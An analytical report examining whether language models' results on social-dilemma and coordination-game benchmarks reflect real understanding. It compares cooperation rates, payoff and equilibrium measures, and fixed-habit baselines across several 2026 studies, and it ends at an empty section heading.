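# Whether AI tests of social dilemmas show an understanding of coordination structure

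## Social dilemmas, coordination games and what a test records

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, or risks losing by cooperating, although all of them do better if all cooperate. Game theorists model these situations as small games with numerical payoffs. Researchers now give these games to large language models, record their choices, and often treat those choices as a sign of how well the models understand cooperation. Some hold that a model can score well without this understanding, and others would ask models directly about causes and prerequisites.

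Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play ten rounds against another player. In each round, both players pick option J or option F. If both pick J, each gets 3 points, and if both pick F, each gets 1. If they pick differently, the player who picked J gets 0 and the player who picked F gets 5. In the example Affonso prints, six rounds have passed and the other player has picked F in the last two. Claude Opus 4.6 still picked J, on the ground that mutual cooperation benefits both sides in the long run. Gemini 3 Pro also picked J, to protect its reputation, and switched to F in round ten. GPT-5 Nano picked F.

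J is the cooperative option here. Suppose the options had carried their usual names and a model had answered "cooperate". Quite different processes could have produced that one word:

- The model worked through the payoffs and concluded that the other player would return the favour in later rounds.
- It recognised a famous game and repeated what people usually write about it. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, suspect something like this: their models did best on the Prisoner's Dilemma, perhaps because the game is simple, perhaps because training text is full of it.
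- It leaned towards "cooperate" because the word is friendlier than "defect".
- It took whichever option came first. This sounds too crude to matter, but Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HarmBench*, found that models facing a plain matching problem mostly chose the first-listed option.

Affonso replaces the action names with random letters, which removes the friendly word "cooperate". The letters do less to stop a model from recalling the game from its training data, because 5, 3, 1 and 0 are the most familiar payoffs in the literature.

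### Four payoffs, four games

The standard notation has a letter for each outcome. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, R is the "reward" that each player gets if both cooperate, and P the "punishment" that each gets if both defect. T is the "temptation", the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, and S is the "sucker" payoff for cooperating with a defector. Affonso's game then looks like this, with your payoff first in each cell:

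| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns you 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. This makes defecting a dominant action, meaning it is best whatever the other player does. Formally, action a strictly dominates action a′ for player i if uᵢ(a, a₋ᵢ) > uᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ) for every combination a₋ᵢ of the other players' actions, where uᵢ is player i's payoff. The other player faces the same table, so both defect and get 1, though both would have got 3 by cooperating. The payoff order T > R > P > S, here 5 > 3 > 1 > 0, makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma.

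GPT-5 Nano's stated reason for choosing F was that defection is the dominant strategy "given the opponent's repeated defections". This is muddled, because a dominant action is best whatever the opponent does.

A player's best choice in that table depends on two comparisons. Defecting is better against a cooperator if T is greater than R, and better against a defector if P is greater than S. Swapping the numbers in either pair produces a different game.

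| Game | T | R | P | S | Order | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | T > R > P > S | defect | defect |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | R > T > P > S | cooperate | defect |
| Chicken | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | T > R > S > P | defect | cooperate |
| Harmony | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | R > T > S > P | cooperate | cooperate |

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Neither action is dominant, and the game has two Nash equilibria, which are sets of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. In one, everyone hunts stag, and in the other, everyone hunts hare. Which action is better depends on what a player expects the other to do. If the other hunter goes for the stag with probability p, hunting stag earns 5p on average and hunting hare earns 3p + (1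 − p), so hunting stag is better when p exceeds one third. Tewolde and colleagues report that GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly struggle to identify and play the better equilibrium. They may be right, but a player who sees both equilibria and doubts that its partner will hunt stag would also hunt hare.

In Chicken, two drivers head for each other. Swerving counts as cooperating, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. In the two pure equilibria, one driver swerves and the other does not. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. With the payoffs above, each swerves with probability p = 1/3, because that makes the expected payoff from swerving, 3p + (1 − p), equal to the expected payoff from driving straight, 5p. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), an experiment on how models treat players who resemble them, used payoffs that raise this probability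 to 90 per cent, and most of the models started at that rate. How often a player should cooperate in Chicken can therefore depend on the size of the payoffs, even though their order alone defines the game.

Harmony is hardly a dilemma, since cooperation is the dominant strategy, but it is useful as a control. The closest equivalent in GT-HarmBench is a set of 28 "No Conflict" scenarios that Cobben and colleagues included as a sanity check. All 15 models scored 96 per cent or better on it, but a model could do just as well by cooperating in every game without reading the payoffs.

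The Stag Hunt and Chicken are also coordination games, because they have several stable outcomes and each player's best choice depends on what the other does. In the Stag Hunt, players do best by matching the other's choice, and in Chicken by differing from it. In Battle of the Sexes, another coordination game, both players want to end up at the same place but each prefers a different one. The public goods game extends the Prisoner's Dilemma to a group. In the three-player version that Tewolde and colleagues use, each unit given returns half a unit to every player, including the giver. Everyone gets 1.5 units if all give and 1 if nobody does, but each player is always half a unit better off keeping theirs.

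Some games have a definite solution that takes several steps to reach. In the Traveler's Dilemma, as Tewolde and colleagues set it up, two players each name a price from $2 to $5, and the player who names the lower price gains at the other's expense. Naming $4 is never worse than naming $5 and sometimes better, so a rational player rules out $5. Once $5 is ruled out, $3 beats $4 in the same way, and then $2 beats $3. Both players end at $2, although both would have got more if they had both named $5. To reach that answer, a player must assume that the other is rational too, and that each knows this about the other.

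### What the payoff table leaves out

All of this concerns one-shot play, in which the players choose once and never meet again. The first Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, however, used repeated play. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher persuaded two colleagues in early 1950 to play a game with this payoff structure a hundred times.

Repeating a game changes what a sensible player does, because a choice in one round can affect the opponent's later choices. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Over Affonso's ten rounds against such an opponent, defecting throughout earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points, and cooperating throughout earns 30. Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 32, because the opponent has no later round in which to retaliate. But if both players see this, both defect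 in round ten. Cooperating in round nine then can't win cooperation in round ten, so both defect in round nine too, and so on back to the first round. This argument, called backward induction, predicts defection in every round when both players know which round is last.

If players don't know which round is the last, they can't reason backward from it to conclude that they should always defect. Tewolde and colleagues use a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, in which each round is followed by another with probability δ = 0.8. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Cooperation earns 2/(1 − δ) = 10 points on average. Defecting at once earns 3 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ) = 7. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, as it is whenever δ is at least (T − R)/(T − P), which is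 one half here. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so repetition does not guarantee cooperation.

The payoffs are thus one part of what this report calls coordination structure, meaning the features of a situation that decide whether cooperation is possible and stable. The others are repetition, information (what each player knows about the other's past or character), communication and enforcement. Tewolde and colleagues varied several of these while keeping the underlying games the same. They rescaled the results so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. With nothing added, six models averaged 0.07. Repeated play with the same partner raised the average to 0.59, and binding contracts about side payments raised it to 0.80. When players changed partners but had a detailed record of each partner's past behaviour, the average was only 0.23,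 even though full cooperation is theoretically possible there too.

Messages and contracts between players can help in one game and do harm in another. Cobben and colleagues added a line to their scenarios describing either an exchange of messages or a binding contract. Averaged over all games, this raised the share of socially best outcomes, though contracts raised it by only three percentage points. In Chicken, mutual crashes rose from 6 per cent to 26 per cent with messages and 38 per cent with contracts, because models that were told the other side would swerve often drove straight on. Driving straight is the best reply to an opponent who swerves, but it causes a crash when both players do it.

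### What benchmarks record

The most common measure is the cooperation rate, the share of choices that are cooperative. Among Affonso's models, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 71.5 per cent, and GPT-5 Nano the lowest, 1.5 per cent. He cites an average of about 37 per cent for people in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas. An average over ten rounds can hide large differences between rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated about 56 per cent of the time overall and stayed above 54 per cent through round nine, but dropped to zero in the last round, when Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time. We can also learn very little from a perfect rate. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B, answering without written reasoning, cooperated in 100 per cent of its Prisoner's Dilemma choices whether it saw no past rounds or eighty of them.

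A second measure is joint payoff, which Cobben and colleagues score as "utilitarian accuracy", the share of cases in which models pick the outcome with the largest total payoff. A third is closeness to equilibrium, which they call Nash accuracy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, choices that score high on one of these measures score low on the other. Claude 4.5 Opus has a utilitarian accuracy of 98 per cent and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 per cent, and scoring the same choices by equilibrium would more or less reverse the ranking. In the Stag Hunt both equilibria are stable, so closeness to equilibrium does not distinguish a pair that hunts stag from a pair that settles for hare.

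Some researchers measure a player's own payoff instead, but this depends on who the other players are. Tewolde and colleagues found that in a public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B earned the second-highest payoff of six models in an evenly mixed population, but the second-lowest once the more successful models made up a larger share. Others compare models with people. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) takes the human cooperation rate as its target, which all five open models in the study missed. That target suits researchers who want models to stand in for human participants, but people do not play the equilibrium either, so a model could match them exactly and be no better at game theory than they are.

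All of these numbers also depend on how the model interprets its goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the socially best action in 75 per cent of Cobben and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, which are stories about topics such as autonomous weapons. Tewolde and colleagues instructed every model to maximise its own points, and there Claude Sonnet 4.5 and every other recent model they tested almost always defected. The two set-ups differ in other ways too, so the instruction alone can't account for the gap. Still, it is hard to believe that the model understood cooperation in one benchmark and not in the other.

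### A working account of understanding

Whether any of these scores reflects understanding depends on what understanding means. In this report, a player understands the coordination structure of a situation to the extent that it can say what would change if the structure changed, and can use that knowledge when choosing. Someone who understands the Prisoner's Dilemma in this sense can explain that swapping the payoffs P and S removes the dominant action, and that a known last round undermines cooperation while an unknown one need not. They will also play differently when these conditions change.

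The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of a car mechanic who can anticipate how changing one part of an engine will affect the others. Stephen Grimm holds that grasping a structure consists in this kind of anticipation, and Alison Hills holds that it requires being able to draw inferences from a relationship as well as accepting that it exists. *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test with three levels based on this idea. What-questions check for information, why-questions for explanations, and counterfactual questions for inferences about how things would have gone in other circumstances. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the questions might be what each player gets if both defect, why they both defect, and what they would do if a court could fine defectors 3 points.

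Philosophers disagree about what understanding is. Barman and colleagues treat it as an ability that shows in behaviour, and argue that examiners judge students the same way, without inspecting their brains. They contrast this view with an "internalist" tradition that treats understanding as a matter of mental states or representations. They cite Luciano Floridi, who doubts that language models understand anything, because they do not reason as animal or human brains do. Kareem Khalifa and Emily Sullivan accept that understanding involves abilities but deny that these are special, since ordinary knowledge involves them too. Philosophers also disagree about whether understanding has to be put into words. Linda Zagzebski ties it to the ability to give reasons, while Grimm allows that it can be inarticulate.

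This last disagreement matters for the phrase "say and use" in the working account, because models can do one without the other. Tewolde and colleagues saw GPT-4o identify an action as dominant in its written reasoning, then submit a random mixture of actions to "stay unpredictable".

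## The view that playing well shows understanding

People usually judge understanding by performance. A shopkeeper who gives credit only to customers who pay, and is stricter with tourists than with neighbours, understands something about trust, even if she has never heard of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Biologists mostly have to judge animals this way, because an animal that punishes a partner for defecting, and cooperates again once the partner makes amends, can't explain why it does so.

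On this view, understanding a kind of situation means being able to act well across many versions of it. A player who always defects does well in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma but badly in many similar games, so one good score is weak evidence of understanding. A player who cooperates when cooperation can last, and defects when it can't, has responded to a real difference between the two cases. We can see this without looking inside the player's head, as Barman and colleagues argued about students. Explanations are not obviously safer evidence, because a model can copy an explanation from a textbook more easily than a good reply to an unfamiliar opponent.

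### A tournament with an uncertain end

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, judge language models by this standard. They ran seven tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Six of the tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of ten hand-written programs and two language models. Each of the five phases had 276 matches, one for every pair of players. Between phases, each type of player gained or lost copies according to its average score per move.

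The programs included tit-for-tat, a Random player, an Alternator that switches between cooperating and defecting regardless of its opponent's moves, and Grim Trigger, which defects permanently once its opponent defects. The most elaborate program, Bayesian, estimates which of four simple strategies its opponent is using and plays the best reply. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash in the first tournaments and GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the later ones. All four are now several generations old. The seventh tournament added Claude 3 Haiku and kept only two of the programs, Bayesian and Random.

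Before each move, a model received the payoffs, the history of the match, an instruction to maximise its total score, and the chance that the match would end after that round. It wrote a short rationale and then its move. The chance of ending was 10, 25 or 75 per cent. By the formula in the previous section, steady mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium here if the chance of another round is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half. The first two conditions meet that requirement and the third does not. The newer models cooperated at these rates:

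| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini stopped cooperating where, in theory, it should. In the 75 per cent condition it grew from 2 copies to 16, while GPT-4o mini died out by the third phase. In one rationale from that condition, GPT-4o mini mentioned the 75 per cent chance of ending and then cooperated because this "could foster trust". If adaptive play is evidence of understanding, GPT-4o mini's failure to adapt must be evidence of a lack of understanding. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that language models are strategic actors, but the table supports that conclusion much better for Gemini than for GPT-4o mini.

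The models also had fairly ordinary scores, ranking between fourth and ninth out of twelve in the six tournaments with the full field. The only other survivor of the 75 per cent condition was Suspicious Tit-for-Tat, a program that defects first and then copies its opponent. With the newer models and a 10 per cent chance of ending, Bayesian grew from 2 copies to 7, while Gemini stayed at 2 and GPT-4o mini reached 3. Few people would say that Suspicious Tit-for-Tat or Bayesian understands cooperation. A defender of the view can answer that these programs play only one game, and that neither could read the rules of Chicken or work out what a contract changes. That is a good answer, but it depends on the models' ability to handle different games, which these tournaments did not test because they varied only the opponents and the chance of ending.

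### Reasoning or recall

Payne and Alloui-Cros give three grounds for thinking that the models reasoned and did not just repeat material from their training data. One is that the situations were new, since the literature contained no matches between these models, some of the programs act partly at random, and a match could stop after any round. This rules out a memorised sequence of moves but not a memorised rule, because a rule such as tit-for-tat also works against new opponents. One Gemini rationale in the 75 per cent condition even included a recommendation of tit-for-tat by name and a reference to its record of success.

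Gemini's usual play in that condition can't have come from tit-for-tat, which opens with cooperation. "Defect when the game is nearly one-shot" is also a textbook rule, but Gemini had to recognise from a percentage that it applied. This shows a modest degree of understanding, more than GPT-4o mini showed.

Another argument for this view is that the models were presumably trained on the same literature and still played in distinct styles. After cooperating with a defector in the seventh tournament, Claude cooperated again 63 per cent of the time, GPT-4o mini 47 per cent and Gemini 9 per cent. This is weak evidence of reasoning, because every fixed program has a distinct style too, including Bayesian (4 per cent on the same measure). Companies also train their models differently, which could produce distinct styles without any reasoning about the game.

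A style that changes sensibly with conditions would be better evidence of understanding, but the results here are mixed. When the chance of the game ending rose from 10 to 25 per cent, Gemini's rate of returning to cooperation after a successful defection fell from 20 to 13 per cent. GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 33 to 56 per cent, although a shorter expected game gives less reason to cooperate. Each of these conditions ran only once, so both changes may be noise.

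Payne and Alloui-Cros also point to the seventh tournament, where Gemini cooperated 92.5 per cent of the time, its highest rate. They infer that it had realised its opponents were not simple automatons. But after a round of mutual cooperation, Gemini cooperated again 99.2 per cent of the time, the same rate as in the earlier tournament with the same chance of ending. It may have kept the same rule and cooperated more often only because its partners were more cooperative.

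The remaining argument for this view is that the models track the opponent in their written reasons. Two other models, one from Google and one from Anthropic, coded about 3,200 of the nearly 32,000 rationales. In both sets of codes, the Gemini and OpenAI players each discussed the opponent in about three quarters of their rationales. After an opponent's defection, the OpenAI players retaliated 76 per cent of the time when they discussed the opponent's thinking and never when they didn't, but there were only about two dozen cases of the second kind.

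Discussing the opponent can mean very little, however. The Google coder looked for a hypothesis about the opponent's strategy, while the Anthropic coder accepted any reaction to the opponent's moves. By the looser standard, simply describing a tit-for-tat response would qualify. Payne and Alloui-Cros praise one example in which Gemini correctly noticed that its opponent was alternating between C and D, and defected. This is the right move against Alternator, which never retaliates. But Gemini's stated reason made no use of the pattern it had noticed. It was that defecting scores more in the coming round whatever the opponent does, which is equally true against tit-for-tat, where defecting is usually a mistake.

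There is also a more general objection: a written reason need not be the cause of the choice. A model might settle on a move and then produce a plausible story, or the history of the match might shape the story and the move separately. Payne and Alloui-Cros raise this themselves and offer several replies:

- The model writes the rationale first and the move afterwards, in a single piece of text, so the rationale constrains the move.
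- The content of the rationales correlates with the moves and with what the opponent has just done.
- Mistakes in the rationales carry over into the moves. Of 146 coded Gemini rationales that mentioned the length of the match in the 75 per cent condition, only one ended in cooperation, and in that one Gemini had worked out the expected length as 4 rounds when it was 1.33. In another match, an OpenAI model wrote that its opponent had always cooperated, and cooperated, although the opponent had defected in the round before.

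The reasons were written before the move, so they could have affected it, but this order doesn't show that they did. The correlations would also appear if the game's history shaped both the reasons and the move. The mistakes are the strongest of this evidence, because the moves fit the false account of the history rather than the true record. Even so, a model that already leaned towards cooperating might have invented a history to match. An experimenter could settle the question by altering the reasoning partway through and seeing whether the move changes, which Payne and Alloui-Cros did not do.

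### New rules around the same dilemma

The view doesn't need the models' written reasons as evidence if their play adapts. CoopEval, the benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, is a better test of whether it does. Tewolde, the lead author, explains in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the dilemma and the models stay the same while only the "cooperation mechanism" around them changes.

The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one that had to answer without any explanation. They played the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma, the public goods game and a Trust Game, in which one player decides whether to invest in another, who then decides whether to share the returns. For most mechanisms, Tewolde and colleagues ran every possible match-up three times. Each model made 8,586 decisions. The prompts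 left out the games' names and gave the actions neutral labels.

Repetition and contracts work as the previous section described. The simple form of reputation shows a partner's own recent rounds, and the detailed form also shows what that partner's earlier partners did. Mediation lets players hand their decision to a third party whose plan they know in advance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a good mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other player delegates too. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted for one of them.

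The scores below are payoffs, not cooperation rates, averaged over the four dilemmas on the previous section's 0-to-1 scale. A player can score above 1 under contracts because they move points from one player to another.

| Mechanism | All six models | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.13 | −0.13 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
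| Reputation, simple | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Reputation, detailed | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 0.45 |

This is better evidence than a raw cooperation rate. A model could cooperate 90 per cent of the time because it is friendly, or because it likes the first option on the list, but neither habit depends on whether a mediator is available. Most of these models defected almost every time in the bare dilemma and cooperated often once a mechanism was in place. A fixed inclination can't produce both results. (Payoff-changing variants apply the same logic to the payoffs themselves.)

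Cooperating under these mechanisms was also good play, in that it earned points. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o was the only model that still cooperated much, and it became less common. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the average score rose to 0.99 or more.

In the two Gemini columns, the version that wrote no reasons did about as well under repetition, mediation and contracts as the version that wrote them. Written reasoning was therefore not necessary for adaptive play, at least for this model. This weakens any argument that relies on the written reasons, but not the view that understanding lies in the play.

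Adding a mechanism also adds words to the prompt, which poses a harder problem. A model may have learned from its training text that people cooperate in repeated games, and may do the same without weighing the chance of another round. Varying that chance is one way to check. Tewolde and colleagues set it at 70, 80 and 90 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the average payoff under repetition hardly changed (1.86, 1.77 and 1.84 points, where universal defection gives 1 and universal cooperation 2). All three chances are well above the one-half threshold for that game, which weakens this result as evidence against understanding. A chance below one half would have been more informative, and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed a test of that kind in the tournament.

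The reputation results are more troubling. As the chance of another round rose from 70 to 90 per cent, the average payoff under simple reputation fell from 1.54 to 1.32, although a longer future gives players more reason to protect their reputations. Under both forms of reputation, models also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

The low scores under reputation don't by themselves prove a lack of understanding, since universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. Tewolde suggests that contracts state the new incentives, while players have to interpret a reputation, and that players in his set-up had no way to agree on what counts as good behaviour. He cautions that CoopEval compares particular versions of these mechanisms, so other versions might rank differently.

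The contracts that the models wrote are some of the best evidence for the view. In CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gains a player one point whatever the other does. If a contract makes a lone defector pay the cooperator two points, defecting on a cooperator earns 1 instead of 3 and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0, so cooperating is now better by one point whatever the other does. To write such a contract, a model has to find what makes cooperation fail and choose a payment large enough to fix it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81 per cent of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least weakly dominant, meaning never worse than defecting and sometimes better. In the public goods game, 94 per cent did. In the Trust Game, most models succeeded only 50 to 67 per cent of the time.

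### Cooperation with a similar player

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* varies what a player knows about its partner. The experimenters told nine models how similar the two players were, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, and sampled ten decisions at each ten-point step.

A similarity score can matter even in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the other player makes the same choice as you with probability b and otherwise defects. With CoopEval's payoffs, cooperating earns 2b on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when b exceeds one half. This argument holds under evidential decision theory, because your choice is evidence about the other player's, but not under causal decision theory, because your choice does not affect theirs.

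Six of the nine models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5) behaved much as the calculation suggests. They always defected at a score of 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score and tended to treat its partner as a separate decision-maker it could not influence. Causal decision theory recommends defecting in that case, so this behaviour is as compatible with understanding as the six models' shift to cooperation. Claude Haiku 4.5 is harder to credit with understanding, because its cooperation peaked at 70 per cent when the score was 80 and then fell to zero, which neither theory recommends. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout.

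The pattern weakens outside the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma. In the public goods game, which has more players, similarity produced much less cooperation, although by the same reasoning the threshold is also one half. In the Stag Hunt and Chicken, the score affected cooperation mostly when it was low. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described the score as a measure of difference. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated even when the prompt said only that a score existed but was unavailable.

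In a further experiment, five of the models were told where the score supposedly came from. Some sources were relevant to cooperation, such as answers to moral dilemmas, but two, dice rolls and coin tosses, were pure chance. Gemini and Claude cooperated more as the score rose, even when it came from dice or coins. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified these scores as noise, but when the score reached 100 per cent, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 per cent of the time and Gemma about 67 per cent.

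## The view that a good score can be earned without understanding

Any test has a finite set of right answers, and more than one process can produce them. The philosopher Ned Block argued this generally in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine whose programmers have stored every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would converse as well as a person, but only by searching a list. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how answers are produced as well as on what they are.

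Nobody could build Block's machine, because there are too many possible conversations, but his argument only needs it to be possible in principle. For the games in this report, though, such a machine is an ordinary program. Each round of Affonso's ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma has four possible outcomes, so a player can face 1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4⁹ = 349,525 different histories. A table with one move for each history fits easily on a phone. If the moves were good, a program using the table would play well without calculating anything about payoffs or opponents.

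Language models almost certainly don't contain such a table, so Block's argument doesn't show that they lack understanding. But it does give a reason to work out which simpler processes could have produced a score before attributing it to understanding. A model might recall the textbook answer to a famous game, or recite definitions that it can't apply. It might also do well without knowing any game theory, through a fixed habit, a generous scoring rule or a fault in the test.

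### A fixed habit

The simplest process is to give the same answer every time. The following example is this report's own. Two copies of a program play each of the four games from the first section once. The payoffs are the same as before except in Chicken, where T is now 4. (At 5, the total when one driver swerves would tie with the total when both do.)

| Game | T, R, P, S | Total if both cooperate | Total if one cooperates | Total if neither cooperates | Pure equilibria |
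|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 6 | 5 | 2 | both defect |
| Stag Hunt | 3, 5, 1, 0 | 10 | 3 | 2 | both cooperate; both defect |
| Chicken | 4, 3, 0, 1 | 6 | 5 | 0 | one cooperates, the other defects |
| Harmony | 3, 5, 0, 1 | 10 | 4 | 0 | both cooperate |

Mutual cooperation has the highest total payoff in every row, so a program that always prints "cooperate" scores 100 per cent on joint welfare without reading the payoffs. A program that always prints "defect" scores zero on that measure, but it scores 100 per cent and looks rational if we test it only on the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and score it by closeness to equilibrium. Across all four games, each program reaches an equilibrium half the time.

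Adding more games helps only if the right answer varies. In a game called Deadlock the order is T > P > R > S, so both players do better if both defect than if both cooperate. For example, two neighbours could water each other's gardens, but each does a better job on their own garden, so if both cooperate, both gardens get worse care. With Deadlock in the set, the cooperating program's score drops to 80 per cent. Cobben and colleagues describe Deadlock in an appendix to GT-HarmBench as a relative of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the benchmark doesn't include it.

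Some real models come close to the cooperating program. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (October 2026) had five small open models play 100 rounds with payoffs T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 and actions named after colours. In one condition, a model kept the same partner and saw the history of their rounds. In the other, the model read in the prompt that its partner would keep changing, and it saw no history with any particular partner. The payoffs were the same in both conditions, but changing partners removes much of the reason to cooperate.

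People in an earlier experiment with the same two conditions cooperated 56 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent with changing ones. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both conditions. Gemma's rate fell only from 93 to 88 per cent, and Falcon's stayed above 87. Llama and Phi reversed the human pattern and cooperated more with changing partners, with Phi's rate rising from 28 to 50 per cent.

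This unresponsive play looks excellent when judged by points. Qwen earned 300 points in each condition because its partner always cooperated too. With changing partners, all five models earned more than the average person, who earned 157. But if Qwen's partner had always defected, the partner would have earned 400 points and Qwen none.

The evidence is weak because each model played each condition only once and the experimenters ran no statistical tests. In the one prompt they print, they also tell the model that it is a human with limited ability to compute optimal strategies, which may have discouraged strategic play.

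A fixed habit is a serious alternative explanation for a good score only on tests where one habit gets most of the answers right. It can't explain the CoopEval results in the previous section.

### A score open to several readings

GT-HarmBench is such a case. GPT-5.1 wrote its scenarios from entries in a catalogue of AI risks compiled at MIT. Each scenario tells the same story twice, once from each player's side, in about 300 words. In one, a psychiatrist running a drug trial must decide whether to explain every risk to patients or hurry them into signing, while a colleague at another hospital faces the same choice. The stories describe the outcomes in words rather than numbers.

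Each model plays both sides and succeeds when its pair of choices has the highest total payoff. In the first version, Cobben and colleagues ran 15 models on 2,009 scenarios and reported success in 62 per cent of cases. The current version has 1,535 scenarios and a success rate of 61 per cent.

Two players choosing at random reach any particular one of the four outcomes 25 per cent of the time. In Battle of the Sexes and a plain matching game called Coordination, two of the outcomes count as successes, so random play succeeds 50 per cent of the time in those games and at least 30 per cent overall. The models score well above that, but comparing them with random play doesn't show how well a program that cooperates out of habit would do.

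Cobben and colleagues don't report the score a program would get by picking the cooperative option wherever there is one, but their scoring rules and scenario counts are enough to calculate it. Coordination and Battle of the Sexes have no cooperative option, so in those games the program would choose at random.

| Game | Scenarios (current version) | Models' average (first version) | Cooperating program (current version) |
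|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 490 | 44% | 100% |
| Chicken | 379 | 80% | 94% |
| Stag Hunt | 317 | 58% | 100% |
| Coordination | 180 | 87% | 50% |
| Battle of the Sexes | 141 | 48% | 50% |
| No Conflict | 28 | 100% | 100% |
| All | 1,535 | 62% | 88% |

The program falls short in Chicken because in 6 per cent of those scenarios the total is highest when only one side gives way. Even if it scored zero in Coordination and Battle of the Sexes, it would still get 78 per cent overall. The best model, Claude 4.5 Opus, scores 88 per cent on the scenarios where its answers were readable, the same as the program with its coin.

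Two members of the research team sorted 30 of the stories into the six games from the text alone and agreed on 26, so a careful reader can find the structure. But a model doesn't need to find it to pick the cooperative option. In the Prisoner's Dilemma stories that Cobben and colleagues print, the options are pairs such as "restrict" and "loosen", "report" and "suppress", or "delay" and "rush", so a model that always recommends the more responsible-sounding option would do very well.

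In the drug trial story, there may also be good reasons to recommend full consent that have nothing to do with the game. The payoffs belong to the two psychiatrists, but the patients are most at risk. A model may base its advice on the patients' welfare without taking the other psychiatrist into account. Most of us would call that good advice, but it is weak evidence that the model understands a Prisoner's Dilemma.

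Low scores are just as ambiguous. Grok 4.1 Fast has the lowest total, 35 per cent, but in 91 per cent of its Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios both sides defect, which is the equilibrium. In Battle of the Sexes, players who can't communicate have no sure way to match. If each gets 2 for matching on their own favourite, 1 for matching on the other's and 0 otherwise, then in the mixed equilibrium each chooses their own favourite two thirds of the time, and they match in 2 × ⅔ × ⅓ = 44 per cent of games. Ideal players might therefore do no better than the models' average of 48 per cent, even though the target is 100.

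The scoring also makes the models look less cooperative than they are. In the current version, both sides cooperate in 47 per cent of Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, both defect in 32 per cent, and only one cooperates in about 21 per cent. So roughly 57 per cent of the individual choices are cooperative. This is the figure comparable with human cooperation rates, which count individual choices.

### Similar scores, different processes

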